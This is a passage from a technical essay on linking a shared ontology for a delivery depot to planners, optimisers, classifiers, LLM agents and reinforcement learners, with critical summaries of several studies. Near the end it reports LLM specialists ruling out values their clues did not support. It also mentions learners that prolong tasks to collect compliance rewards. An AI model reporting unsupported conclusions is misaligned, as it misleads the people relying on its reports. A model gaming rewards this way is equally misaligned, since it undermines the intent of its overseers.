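| C1, C2, C3 | 750 | 0 | A too heavy |

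Capacity alone allows two loadings, and the hazard rule excludes one of them. The remaining loading puts C1 and C3 in van A and C2 in van B, which is also the planner's answer.

An optimiser normally also needs a quantity to minimise or maximise, and the ontology doesn't contain one. Suppose the dispatcher wants as much spare capacity as possible in van A for a collection on the way. Loading C1 and C2 leaves 50 kg free, and loading C1 and C3 leaves none. If the translator omitted the hazard constraints, the optimiser would return the forbidden loading and report it as optimal, which is correct for the problem it received.

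The hazard constraints also mention C1 and C2 by name, while the ontology's rule covers every food crate and every hazardous crate, including any that arrive tomorrow. The optimiser's constraints therefore have to be regenerated whenever the stock changes, and their number grows quickly. With 20 food crates, 10 hazardous ones and 5 vans, the rule becomes 1,000 inequalities.

All three kinds of constraint are standard. Ofoghi, Mak-Hau and Yearwood (2020), in *A Knowledge Representation Approach to Automated Mathematical Modelling*, wrote an OWL ontology of optimisation models, with classes such as decision variable, objective function and constraint. In their terms, the depot uses set partitioning (exactly one), 0-1 knapsack constraints (weights under a limit) and set packing (at most one). They found that a short list of constraint types covered all the production-planning problems in a standard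 textbook. If that holds more widely, a translator needs a modest set of templates, and the hard part is choosing the right one for each rule.

### What OWL has no place for

The `load` action and the optimiser's objective both came from outside the ontology, and even a better translator could not have extracted them from it. OWL axioms describe what is true, but OWL has no construct for an action that makes a true fact false. A designer can describe loading in OWL as a thing with properties, but a reasoner treats the description as more data and does not carry out the change.

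OWL handles costs a little better, because it can store the cost of a trip as a number. But it can't express that a lower cost is preferable, or add up the weights of a van's crates and compare the total with the van's capacity.

OWL also has no native way to express uncertainty. If a trained classifier gives a crate a 70% chance of being hazardous, the team has to set a threshold and record the crate as hazardous or not. The planner and the optimiser then treat that label as certain. To share actions, costs and probabilities among its agents, a team has to keep them alongside the ontology, in terms that match it.

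### Missing facts become false ones

In the depot's ontology, C3 is an ordinary crate, and no crate belongs to more than one of the three subclasses, so C3 is not hazardous. The PDDL problem file leaves out the fact that C3 is ordinary because no precondition needs it. The planner still treats C3 as not hazardous, because `(hazardous C3)` is not in the list of starting facts and a classical planner takes any fact missing from that list as false.

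The two routes give the same answer as long as the records are complete. Suppose nobody recorded what C3 contains. The ontology no longer entails that C3 is safe, so a reasoner would return "unknown". The problem file stays the same, so the planner still loads C3 into van A with the food. The rule engine finds no fact that would block C3, and the optimiser has no hazard inequality that keeps C3 apart from C1. If C3 is in fact hazardous, no loading works, because C1 would need a van to itself and the other two crates together weigh more than either van can carry.

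A planner can also lack a precondition rather than a fact. *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that may serve water in a dirty cup because its planner contains nothing about dirty cups. The paper's system, COWP, asks a large language model a question before each step of a plan, such as whether the robot should still pour water into a broken cup. If the model answers no, COWP adds a precondition to the action and plans again. In tests on 1,085 awkward situations, proposed by 112 volunteers for 12 dining tasks, COWP succeeded more often than the earlier systems it was compared with. It would not help with C3, because the depot's planner already has the right precondition and lacks only the observation.

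Planners take the closed-world reading because the alternative is hard to compute. *Logic, Probability and Action* (2020) explains that if an agent's initial knowledge may be any set of logical formulas, working out what follows from it is undecidable, meaning that no program can do it in every case. Restricting the knowledge to something like a database table solves this but brings in the closed-world assumption, which the paper calls "not really desirable for robotics". It also describes a compromise that requires complete knowledge only of the predicates a question mentions. At the depot, a SHACL check could require every crate to carry exactly one of the three labels before the planner runs. C3 would fail the check, and somebody would have to inspect it or decide what to assume.

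### OntoPlan

Translating an ontology into PDDL by hand means repeating part of the work whenever either side changes. *ONTOPLAN* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) removes this step in a system that plans household tasks for a simulated robot, by giving the ontology and the planner the same vocabulary. Each class in the ontology corresponds to one PDDL type, and each relation to one predicate with the same name. The logical constraints also match. A program can therefore copy a stored fact into the planner's problem file without rewording it.

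The store has three layers, one each for the ontology, the fixed features of a building (such as rooms and the connections between them), and objects with their current states. Agents access it through the two operations to which Gruber reduced an agent's interface. *Ask* queries the store without changing it. *Tell* inserts and deletes triples in the third layer when the robot acts or an observation comes in.

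After each change, the database applies the ontology's rules and stores the facts that follow, a process called materialisation. In one building with 388 objects, this expanded 2,908 recorded triples to 19,394. When the robot takes a toothbrush out of a cabinet, for example, *tell* adds that the right hand holds the toothbrush and deletes that the toothbrush is inside the cabinet. The database then infers that the robot is carrying the toothbrush and drops the inferred fact that the cabinet contains it. If the robot walks to the exercise room, *tell* changes only the robot's location, and the database infers the toothbrush's new room, floor and building. In the depot, the same kind of rule would update the location of every crate in van A when the van drives off.

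Language models handle the steps that require understanding the user's request. One LLM agent decides whether to ask the user a question, search the building or start planning. Another searches the store, a third writes the goals and constraints as PDDL formulas, and a fourth orders them as subgoals. "Wash Sam's T-shirt and put it back on the bed" becomes a subgoal with the T-shirt in the washer and the washer on, followed by a goal with the T-shirt on the bed. Fast Downward finds the actions for each subgoal, and OntoPlan writes their effects back into the store before planning the next.

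Some instructions, such as keeping one door closed, must hold throughout a plan, but Fast Downward does not accept such constraints. OntoPlan instead adds a flag that any action breaking the instruction would set, and requires the flag to stay false. The same method could encode the depot's hazard rule for a planner, instead of writing it into the preconditions of `load`.

Nam and colleagues compared OntoPlan with two earlier systems, SayPlan and DELTA, on 150 tasks in five buildings. Each building was tested at three sizes, with 50 to 1,269 objects. SayPlan retrieves parts of a map of the building as text, and a language model writes the plan. In DELTA, a language model writes the planner's files. All three systems used the language model GPT-4o and the same 16 basic actions.

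| System | Share of tasks completed | Tokens per task | Tasks with no plan returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoPlan | 0.89 | 18,100 | 1 |
| SayPlan | 0.27 | 216,000 | 51 |
| DELTA | 0.13 | 100,600 | 84 |

DELTA's failures show why the matching vocabulary helps. DELTA produced no plan for 84 tasks. In 61 of them, the files the model wrote referred to undeclared objects, and in 18 more they lacked starting facts that the planner needed. In OntoPlan, a program builds the starting state from the store, so such mistakes are unlikely. All 149 plans that OntoPlan returned ran with no unmet preconditions. It still failed 17 tasks, 13 of them because a language model matched a phrase to the wrong object or place, such as "the study" to a bedroom.

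Nam and colleagues also tested OntoPlan with parts removed. When a language model had to write the action sequence itself, without the planner and its feedback, success fell from 0.89 to 0.31. When the model received the whole building as text instead of searching the store, success hardly changed (0.87), but in the largest buildings token use rose from 19,700 to 72,700 per task. Neither test isolates the effect of the ontology, which would require a version that kept the planner and the search but gave the two sides different vocabularies, or one that left out the inferred facts.

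The conditions also favoured the planner. The store started with every relevant fact about the building, taken from an existing dataset's annotations, so the planner could safely treat missing facts as false. OntoPlan has not been tested on camera images or partially observed buildings, and Nam and colleagues point out that an ontology can add what follows from the recorded facts but cannot recover what nobody observed. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model would probably make fewer of the errors that ruined the baselines' plans. The shared vocabulary also needs maintenance, because although a new building needs only new facts, a new kind of action or relation requires matching changes to the ontology and the PDDL domain.

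### Robots with different abilities

The depot's `load` action does not specify who does the loading. If only a forklift can lift C3, the action needs a third parameter for the loader and a precondition such as `(can-lift ?r ?c)`, and the store needs facts about what each loader can lift. *KGLAMP* (Shek, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), a planning system for teams of different kinds of robots, keeps facts about capabilities in a graph of triples, for example that robot A has the capability "pickup". Two other graphs record how objects are related and where they can be reached. KGLAMP has no OWL reasoner.

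In KGLAMP, a language model writes the PDDL problem in stages. It states the goal, then identifies the relevant relations, the properties and abilities, and the reachable places, consulting the graph for each. A planner then solves the problem.

If the plan fails, the model proposes several corrections to the graph and estimates how likely each is to be right. KGLAMP applies each correction, runs the planner again and chooses the one with the highest value of *p*/(Δ*c*)^λ, where *p* is the estimated likelihood and Δ*c* is the number of steps the correction adds to the plan. λ, which Shek and colleagues set to 2, controls how heavily extra steps count. In one task, a robot could not put a watch in a drawer because the drawer was closed and the symbolic model lacked the requirement that it be open. KGLAMP added the requirement, and the new plan opened the drawer first. The formula divides by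 zero when a correction leaves the plan's length unchanged.

KGLAMP completed 76.5% of 51 household tasks. LaMMA-P, the strongest of the four systems compared with it, completed 51%, and all the systems used GPT-5. KGLAMP's rate fell to 60.7% without replanning and to 37.2% without any of the graphs. Removing the graphs comes closer to testing the shared representation than anything in the OntoPlan study, because the planner stayed in place. But the graphs supply facts as well as a way of organising them, so the drop does not show how much the organisation contributes.

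The language model still writes the planner's file, and Shek and colleagues report that it may produce predicates that break the domain's definitions. Copying the starting facts from the store, as OntoPlan does, would prevent many of these errors. KGLAMP handles an incomplete record better. When Shek and colleagues left 12 important objects out of its initial graphs, so that a model that interprets camera images had to find them, KGLAMP completed 64% of the tasks, against 12% for LaMMA-P.

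### Generating the optimiser's model

For large problems, a program generates the optimiser's inequalities, and specialists often have to write a new generator for each kind of problem. *Graph-Based Specification and Automated Construction of ILP Problems* (Ehmes, Kratz and Schürr, 2022) describes GIPS, a tool that produces the generator from a short specification. GIPS works on a typed graph, which has classes, relations and facts much like an ontology's but no logical reasoner.

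A GIPS user describes a pattern, such as a virtual server and a physical server with enough processors for it. GIPS finds every place in the graph where the pattern fits and creates one 0-1 variable for each. In the depot, the pattern "a crate and a van that can carry it" fits all six pairs. If C3 weighed 350 kg, it would not match van B, and the optimiser would have one variable fewer. A pattern concerns only one match at a time, so the user states limits on totals separately, once for each class. GIPS then turns a single limit on physical servers into one inequality for each physical server in the graph.

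Ehmes and colleagues tested GIPS by placing 40 virtual networks on a simulated data centre of 80 servers, and compared it with a generator that experts had written by hand. The GIPS specification and its supporting code took 85 lines, against more than 2,000 for the hand-written generator. GIPS took 613 seconds in total against 816, about 25% less. Its communication cost was about 7% higher, which they considered roughly equal. They tested only one problem, so it isn't clear how well the savings carry over to others.

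A system of this kind can go wrong when the graph has gaps. In *Graph-Grounded Optimization*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) use database queries to draw the variables, constraints and coefficients of seven problems from knowledge graphs. They work for the company behind the database. One problem was to choose which countries should receive health funding, with a bonus for covering several world regions. Many country records had no region, so every selection earned the same bonus, which therefore did not affect the result. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru argue that working from a graph makes such gaps visible, since anyone who inspects the query's output will notice the constant. That is true, but someone has to inspect the output, because the solver still runs normally and returns a list of countries. Checking the stored records before each run would be safer.

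Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, use an OWL ontology to set the constraints of an optimisation problem. Their system, OntoCBF, keeps warehouse robots at a safe distance from people, from each other and from restricted zones. Every twentieth of a second, each robot solves for the acceleration closest to its controller's output that satisfies a set of inequalities. The ontology determines which inequalities apply. One of its axioms requires hazardous payloads to stay 2 metres from people, while other payloads need only 0.8 metres. When a robot picks up something recorded as a chemical, the reasoner infers from the class hierarchy that the payload is hazardous, and the system adds the stricter inequality to the robot's problem without needing a separate rule for chemicals.

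Wu and colleagues compared OntoCBF with the same controller using a hand-written table of distances and braking strengths. They also tried a cautious version of the table, which treats anything unlisted like the weakest and most restricted entry. The figures below are the percentages of simulated 40-second episodes in which a robot broke at least one distance rule.

| Team | Hand-written table | Cautious table | OntoCBF |
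|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and payloads known at design time | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| New kinds of robot | 89 | 17 | 20 |
| New kind of payload | 99 | 20 | 22 |
| New combination of robot and payload | 100 | 28 | 40 |

The ontology made no difference for the team that the engineers had planned for. It outperformed the plain table when something new arrived, a situation that the optimiser's version of the hazard rule handled badly in the depot. The cautious table, which represents a careful engineer's work, was at least as safe as the ontology, but teams using it made only 65% as many deliveries when there were new kinds of robot. Even the lowest of these rates is high, partly because the simulated people ignored the robots.

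The experiments also show that a subclass can inherit its parent's rules but not always its numbers. A heavy drone is a drone, so every distance rule for drones applies to it. But it brakes less strongly than an ordinary drone, and when it inherited the ordinary drone's braking strength, the result could be an inequality that no acceleration would satisfy. With the most aggressive setting, this happened in every test encounter with a person, and 48% of the encounters ended too close. OntoCBF therefore lets a new class reuse its parent's braking strength only if the new class can accelerate at least as hard as its parent in every direction.

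OntoCBF uses an open-world reasoner, but the optimisation problem it builds is closed-world, so missing facts are in effect treated as false. Each object is subject only to the rules of the classes that the reasoner can prove it belongs to. If a payload's label is missing, the reasoner cannot classify it as hazardous, and the optimisation problem therefore has no inequality keeping it 2 metres from people. Like the planner with C3, the robot behaves as though the payload were harmless. Wu and colleagues list safe defaults for unknown labels as future work. They tested treating every payload as hazardous, which reduced violations slightly but cut ordinary deliveries by about a third.

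OntoCBF's remaining violations came from conflicts, in which a robot could satisfy each inequality alone but not all of them together. Wu and colleagues prove that some conflicts are unavoidable with distance rules of this type. If two robots approach a third from opposite sides, each pair's inequality is calculated as if the middle robot could use all its braking for that pair. The depot has the same problem if somebody records C3 as hazardous. The facts are then consistent with the ontology, but no loading of all three crates satisfies both the weight limits and the hazard rule. When no acceleration satisfies every inequality, OntoCBF chooses one that keeps the total violation small, and it gives people no priority over restricted zones. The depot's ontology doesn't rank its requirements either, so the dispatcher has to decide which crate stays behind.

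## How learned agents are tied to a shared vocabulary

Translating the depot's ontology for a planner or an optimiser meant matching its names to names in the other system. The class of hazardous crates became the planner's predicate `hazardous`, and the pair of C2 and van B became one of the optimiser's variables. A trained model has no such names inside it. The program that sorts crates by photograph is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusted until the program's answers matched the examples. No single number stands for "hazardous", and training the program again from a different random start would produce different numbers.

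Engineers connect a trained model to the shared vocabulary through its inputs and outputs, which they control. They can fix the set of labels it chooses from, put the vocabulary into a language model's prompt, let the model act only through tools defined in the shared terms, or write its rewards in those terms. Gruber's definition of commitment to an ontology allows all of these methods because it concerns only an agent's observable actions.

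### Labels with confidences

The depot's classifier takes a photograph and returns a score for each class of crate:

```
C4:  FoodCrate 0.08   HazardousCrate 0.70   OrdinaryCrate 0.22
```

The labels are the ontology's own class names, but the model learned to apply them from photographs that people had labelled. If those people went by orange warning stickers, the model has learned to detect stickers. The ontology may instead define hazardous goods by an official list, in which case the model and the ontology will disagree about a hazardous crate that has no sticker.

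The scores must also add up to 1, so a crate unlike anything in the training photographs still gets one of the three labels, sometimes with a high score. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vision system that learned from summer images and behaves differently once the leaves change colour. It also cites evidence that a model's estimate of its own uncertainty becomes less reliable on unfamiliar data, which is when the depot would need it most.

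Recording the classifier's score as a fact hides how uncertain it was. Suppose 1,000 crates arrive, 20 of them hazardous, and the classifier flags 90% of the hazardous crates and 5% of the others. It flags 18 hazardous crates and 49 harmless ones, so about one flag in four is right, and the depot makes 49 needless inspections. The two hazardous crates it misses are a bigger problem, because the store lists them as harmless in the same words as crates that somebody opened and checked.

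GURU, a system that the company MSBAI builds for engineering and space operations, keeps the two kinds of information apart. Its agents exchange typed records that state units, limits and sources. A record may also carry learned fields, such as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images or phrases. Agents use learned fields to find related cases, but the rules engine never treats them as evidence that a value is valid. A depot record on this pattern might look like this:

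```
crate C4
  weight           180 kg               source: floor scale
  hazardous        unknown              source: none
  image_embedding  [0.12, -0.87, ...]   learned
  hazard_score     0.70                 learned
```

The score can send an inspector to C4, and the embedding can find earlier crates that looked like it. Neither can fill in `hazardous`.

The separation is weaker when a model also writes the trusted fields. In GURU, language models translate people's requests into the typed records, and a wrong weight entered by a model can pass every check, just as one entered by a clerk can.

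Grosvenor and colleagues work for MSBAI, and their evidence is more about the rules than the separation. In an earlier test, GURU generated grids for airflow simulations on 312 aircraft surfaces. The full system scored 98% on a measure of how well the grids capture the thin layer of air next to the surface. It scored 85% without the symbolic constraints, while removing the learned embeddings lowered the score by 23 points. No version of the system let the rules engine trust the learned fields, so the test does not show how that would have affected the score.

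### A language model held to a schema

A language model can take a document as input and return a record whose fields accept only the ontology's terms. Software can reject anything else. Other programs can then read the record, although a permitted value may still be wrong.

Shan, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, measured the effect of the list of permitted terms. They wrote 24 synthetic cases about choosing a promoter, the stretch of DNA that controls how strongly a cell makes a protein. For each case, the model had to record five attributes, such as the protein's toxicity and how hard it is to fold. One model, Kimi, went through the cases three times with the full vocabulary, three times with part of it, and three times in free text.

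| Vocabulary | Agreement on the state | Share of values that broke the schema | Share of cases with identical records in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.989 | 0 | 0.958 |
| Partial | 0.925 | 0.400 | 1.000 |
| Free text | 0.772 | 0.961 | 0.833 |

Each row covers 360 values (24 cases, three runs, five attributes), so the agreement scores amount to 4 mismatches with the full vocabulary, 27 with part of it and 82 in free text. The zero in the first row is not a finding, because the set-up ruled out violations. In free text, about 346 of the 360 values broke the schema, but 278 still counted as agreeing, so at least about 264 did both. The model apparently had most of the content right but put it in words that a program could not have matched, and the vocabulary mainly corrected the wording.

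The same experiment then tested the model's decisions. Each case had a written policy that named the right action for each state of the attributes, and the model tried each case five times, for 120 runs per condition. Without the policy, it chose the right action in 25.8% of runs when given the raw evidence and 24.2% when given the typed state. The share of answers that were too strong did fall, from 55.0% with the raw evidence to 30.8% with the typed state. Given both the typed state and the policy, the model chose the right action in every run. An ordinary program that applied the policy also scored 100%, whether it read the state from RDF or from a plain dictionary. The two formats tied by design, because the same rule engine ran on both.

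The jump from 24.2% to 100% is unsurprising, because the policy defined the right answer and a model without it had to guess. It is still a useful warning that a team can agree on a vocabulary without agreeing on how to act on it. Everyone at the depot may record C2 as hazardous while one loader gives it a van of its own and another sends it back to the customer.

Shan and colleagues cite this jump to support their recommendation to run the policy as a program instead of asking a model to apply it. But the model also made no mistakes when given the policy, so their results don't support the recommendation. A program may well be safer when the policy is long or the cases are messy, but a test of one model on 24 synthetic cases can't show that.

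### An ontology in the prompt

A program can also convert an ontology's definitions, normal ranges and regulations into text and put them in the prompt of a learned model. This constrains what the model reads, but nothing checks the model's answer against the ontology.

Tuan (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, reports that this helps most on the subjects the model's training covered least. Tuan developed FAOS, the enterprise platform that supplied the ontologies, and so has a stake in the result. The study ran 50 tasks, ten in each of five industries, three times under each of four conditions, for 600 runs in all. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, wrote the answers and then graded them against an answer key taken from FAOS's ontology. No human expert checked the grades.

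The study tested the model with no added context, with eight paragraphs of plain text from the ontology's documents, and with a structured version that had sections on roles, domain concepts and handovers. A fourth condition added a quality check to the structured version and scored about the same (0.80 overall).

| Industry | No context | Plain text | Structured ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial technology | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
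| Insurance | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Healthcare | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Vietnamese banking | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Vietnamese insurance | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| All | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The structured ontology raised scores by 0.29 and 0.28 in the two Vietnamese industries and by an average of 0.12 in the other three. Tuan attributes the larger gains to the rarity of Vietnamese regulations in the model's training data. That is plausible, but the study did not measure what the training data contained. The answer key also came from the ontology, so the model with the ontology could in effect look up the answers, and it had the most room to improve in the industries where it started lowest.

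The plain-text results weaken the claim further. Plain text raised scores about as much in financial technology (0.28) and healthcare (0.29) as in Vietnamese banking (0.30) and Vietnamese insurance (0.27). The wide gap between the Vietnamese industries and the rest appears only with the structured version, largely because that version did worse than plain text in financial technology and healthcare.

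The overall difference between plain text and the structured ontology was not statistically significant. The plain text in the study came from the ontology itself, so the comparison comes close to isolating the value of the structure. For the same reason, Tuan expects the ontology to do better against the disorderly documents that companies really have, and he may be right.

The ontology lowered the model's scores on some familiar subjects. On a question about PCI-DSS, the security standard for payment cards, the model scored 1.00 without help and 0.42 with the structured ontology. Tuan suggests that the added material crowded out what the model already knew, but crowding alone does not explain the drop, because plain text of similar length left the score at 1.00.

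### Tools and actions defined in shared terms

A model may ignore a rule in its prompt, but a tool can reject any call that breaks the rule. *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (Zhou, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proposes compiling an ontology into tools that enforce its constraints. At the depot, a generator could turn the definition of `load` into a tool that takes one crate and one van. Each call would either add a fact to the store or return an error. If C1 is in van A and the model calls `load(C2, A)`, the tool returns an error citing rule 2. An ordinary tool schema of the kind that MCP uses would accept the call, because both arguments have the right type.

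Like the depot's rule engine, such a tool can check only the facts in the store and does not look ahead to the crates still on the floor.

An ontology can also determine which tools a model is given. In FAOS, each tool has a place in a hierarchy of domains, such as payments within financial technology. A tool gets a domain score of 1.0 if its domain matches the task's exactly, 0.5 if its domain is a broader one that contains the task's, and 0 otherwise. The platform combines this score with others for wording, capability and role. A tool for several industries must meet the strictest industry's quality threshold. Tuan's 600 runs did not test any of this.

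LLM agents can coordinate by using one small set of actions. In *DR. WELL* (Nourzad, Yang and colleagues, 2025), LLM agents push blocks into a goal zone on a simulated grid. A block of weight 2 moves only if two agents push the same side at the same time. The agents plan with five actions: wait for other agents, meet at a given side of a block, move to a block, push it, and step back from it.

Agents without a job first talk in a shared channel. Each proposes a block and gives its reasons, and in a second round each commits to one. They go ahead with a block that needs two agents only if at least two commit to it. Each agent then writes its own plan without showing it to the others. The plans can still fit together because "meet at the left side of block 3, two agents" means the same thing in each plan. A controller checks each action's preconditions and breaks it into single moves, and the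 simulation reports whether the action worked. If a partner has not arrived when the waiting time runs out, the controller marks the meeting as failed and goes on to the next step, which may be the push that needed the partner.

With this arrangement, the agents delivered nearly all the blocks after the first few episodes and needed fewer moves over time, although negotiating took extra clock time. The baseline agents kept crowding round the same block and left the heavy ones. These results don't show that the vocabulary caused the difference, because the baseline agents also received a symbolic description of the grid. They could not negotiate, remember earlier episodes or revise their plans, and any of these limitations could explain the gap.

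The five actions suit this one game, and a fixed set of actions also limits which mistakes agents can fix. For example, a depot robot with `load` but no `unload` could not correct a wrongly loaded van.

### Rewards written in someone else's terms

A reinforcement learner learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It takes in a state, described by features its designers chose, and returns an action. It can't read a rule such as "no hazardous goods with food", and its features may not include one that corresponds to "hazardous".

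*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to get a learner to follow a rule without adding the rule's terms to its features. The method is named after a *Star Wars* device that limits what a droid can do. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. Its features cover its own position and the locations of the items and the guests. The host wants every guest to get exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor to get alcohol. This rule depends on who each guest is, how old they are and what they have already received, and the robot has features for none of these.

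The bolt works as follows:

1. The host writes the rule over the host's own features, in a temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic.
2. Software converts the rule into an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves from one to another as events happen. Its current state records how much of the rule the events so far have satisfied.
3. While the robot acts, the bolt watches the host's features and advances the automaton. It sends the robot extra reward when the events satisfy the rule, and it also sends the automaton's current state as a bare code.
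4. The robot adds the code to its own features and learns in the usual way.

The robot has no definition of the code. Suppose code 5 means that the guest at table 2 has had a drink but no snack. Whenever the code is 5, taking another drink to table 2 never leads to the bonus, while taking a snack there does, so the robot learns to take the snack. Nobody has to write a mapping between the two sets of features, because each action changes both what the robot senses and what the bolt senses. The robot needs the code because, without it, the situations before and after the drink arrives could look identical to the robot, and it would have to act the same way in both.

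De Giacomo and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning over the robot's features *s* and the codes *q* finds the best policy for the combined rewards. The reward for a step is

```
R(q, s, a, q', s')  =  R_robot(s, a, s')  +  sum of r_i over every rule i

that the new code q' marks as satisfied
```

where *a* is the action, the primes mark the situation after it, and *r_i* is the bonus for rule *i*. The host's features do not appear in this formula. But they could still matter indirectly, by affecting what happens next. The proof dismisses this possibility on the ground that the new code follows from the old code and the host's *new* features, so the old ones aren't needed. This is correct for the code, but the robot's next state and the host's next features might still depend on the old ones. The result therefore needs a further condition: once the robot has its own features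 and the code, the hidden features must not help to predict what comes next. In the party experiment the guests sat at fixed, known tables, so position was enough to tell one guest from another.

The depot may not meet this condition. Suppose a loading robot senses bays and vans but no labels, and a bolt enforces the hazard rule. If chemicals always arrive at bay 3, the robot can learn not to take crates from bay 3 to a van with food in it. If hazardous and ordinary crates arrive at the same bay and look alike to the robot, it can't tell them apart unless someone gives it the label, and without the label it will settle on whatever behaviour earns the most reward on average.

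The experiments cover cases where the method should work. In the video game Breakout, the bolt required the player to clear the columns of bricks from left to right, though the player's features described only the paddle and the ball. Two players with different abilities used the same bolt, and each learned its own way to follow the rule. With two guests, the party robot learned to follow its rule after about a minute of simulation. De Giacomo and colleagues set each time limit so that the learner would always find a policy that followed the rule. The results therefore show that such learning is possible, but not how often it would fail under a time limit fixed in advance.

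The method doesn't guarantee compliance during or after training. The bolt's rewards compete with the robot's other rewards, so if the robot earns 1 point for each crate it loads and loses 0.5 for each forbidden pairing, it gains by breaking the rule. To prove that a trained robot will comply, somebody has to model how its actions affect the rule-giver's features, a mapping the method doesn't otherwise require.

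In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan set the bolts' rewards to penalise violations instead of rewarding compliance, because a learner rewarded for complying may prolong its task to collect more. They treat each rule as a separate objective, rank the rules, and use an algorithm to calculate penalties large enough to enforce the ranking. If no rule ever forces the learner to break another, the resulting policy minimises the expected number of violations, with later ones counting for less. Users can suspend a rule after training by setting its penalty to zero.

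In return, the learner and the bolt must label situations identically. The labels depend on the learner's own state and action, so the depot's robot would need to observe or infer which crates are hazardous. A team that already shares an ontology can meet this requirement more easily than strangers could, and having the penalties calculated is worth that requirement.

### A language model that directs other agents

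Even when every agent uses the shared terms correctly, a system still needs a way to choose which agent to ask next. Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir used a language model as the planner that makes this choice in *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning*. The task was a puzzle about four houses, each with one resident, colour, pet and drink. Three specialists held two clues each, and a shared memory listed the values still possible for each of the 16 slots. In each round, the planner chose a specialist and a slot, and the specialist returned the values it could rule out. The specialists were either language models told to use only their own clues or programs in the logic programming language Prolog.

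| Specialists | Rounds | Outcome | Steps that the specialist's own clues did not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, clues in English | 48 | Solved | 4 of 36 |
| Language models, clues in Prolog style | 40 | Solved | 12 of 63 |
| Prolog programs | 31 | Stalled | 0 |

The language models solved the puzzle partly by ruling out values that their clues did not exclude. These guesses were harmless in the puzzle, but at the depot a specialist that ruled out "hazardous" without grounds could put chemicals next to food. The Prolog programs never guessed, but the planner made progress in only 5 of its 31 rounds with them because it kept asking similar questions.

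Osama and colleagues blame the planner, and the puzzle itself supports them. At the start, everyone knows that the bird is in house 1, that Bob lives in the blue house 2 and drinks tea, and that Carol lives in house 3 and drinks coffee. If the specialists or the shared memory also apply the rule that no two houses share a value, six questions are enough:

| Question | Clue that answers it | Result |
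|---|---|---|
| Who lives in house 1? | David does not live there | Alice, so David is in house 4 |
| What colour is house 3? | Green is immediately to the right of blue | Green |
| What colour is house 1? | Alice lives in the red house | Red, so house 4 is yellow |
| Which pet is in house 3? | The dog is next door to Bob | Dog |
| Which pet is in house 4? | The fish is not in the yellow house | Cat, so the fish is in house 2 |
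| What do they drink in house 1? | The milk is where the bird is | Milk, so house 4 has water |

Only ten slots are open at the start, so there are 30 possible questions to ask the three specialists. Under the same assumption, a simple program that kept asking all 30 in turn would have solved the puzzle without having to choose which to ask.

The test used one puzzle, and the main comparison is based on single runs. According to the paper's introduction, extra checks enabled the planner to solve the puzzle with the Prolog specialists, but the results include no such run. All three variations on the Prolog set-up stalled, including one that let the planner ask about several slots at once. For a team with symbolic specialists, the safer design is to let an ordinary program choose the questions and use the language model only to interpret people's requests, much as OntoPlan leaves the choice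 of actions to a planner.

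## How agents read and change one shared state

The puzzle had a fixed solution, so once a specialist had correctly ruled out a value, nobody had to check it again. At the depot, crates move and labels change while agents are still deciding what to do. If people, planners and robots all work from one store of facts, they need a procedure for changing those facts.

### One change, step by step

Suppose the depot's ontology now includes the action `load`. All three crates are on the floor and both vans are empty. A robot puts C1 into van A as follows:

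```
1. READ      C1      on the floor, food, 200 kg       version 4
             van A   empty, 500 kg of room            version 7

2. PROPOSE   load(C1, A)

3. CHECK     Is C1 still on the floor?                      yes
             Does van A have room for 200 kg?               yes
             Would food and hazardous goods share a van?    no

4. COMMIT    delete  on_floor(C1)
             add     in(C1, A)
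             set     room(A) to 300
             C1 is now version 5, van A version 8

5. SEE       other agents read the new facts
```

A record's version number goes up by one whenever somebody changes it. The proposal in step 2 changes nothing. In step 3 the store compares it with the current facts, which may differ from what the robot read. Committing a change makes it permanent and visible to everyone. The store must make all the edits in step 4 or none of them, because if it stopped after the deletion, C1 would be neither on the floor nor in a van. It must also check and commit in one uninterrupted operation, so that no other change can happen between the two.

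Once the new facts are in the store, the rule engine adds `blocked(C2, A)`, and the planner's next problem file starts with C1 in the van. An agent that doesn't reread the store keeps using the old facts unless the store notifies it.

The commit changes only the record, and the robot still has to lift the crate. If the store commits before the lift, the record is wrong for a minute or so. If it commits after the lift, a second robot may set out for the same crate before then. The designer can record another fact for the interval, such as `reserved(C1, robot1)`.

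RDF4J, an open-source Java toolkit for RDF data, can check changes as part of the commit. According to RDF4J's *Validation With SHACL*, it works out which SHACL conditions a change could affect, fetches any related facts and tests those conditions. If one fails, so does the commit, and the agent receives a report identifying the record and value at fault. RDF4J also checks the stored data when somebody edits the conditions, and rejects a new condition that the data already break.

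Two changes can each pass such a test but break a rule together. Suppose van A already holds C1, a food crate. A robot proposes to load van A with C3, which the store lists as ordinary, just as an inspector opens C3, finds chemicals and proposes to relabel it as hazardous. Neither change breaks rule 2 on its own, but together they would put a hazardous crate in a van with food. RDF4J can make writers commit one after another, so that it checks the later change against the result of the earlier one.

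This keeps the store consistent but may not protect the food. If the robot commits first, the store rejects the inspector's correct label and keeps listing C3 as ordinary. A depot would do better to reject only actions that would break a rule. It should accept observations and raise an alarm when one reveals a broken rule. Ordering the commits also doesn't settle which of two conflicting observations is right.

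### Blackboards

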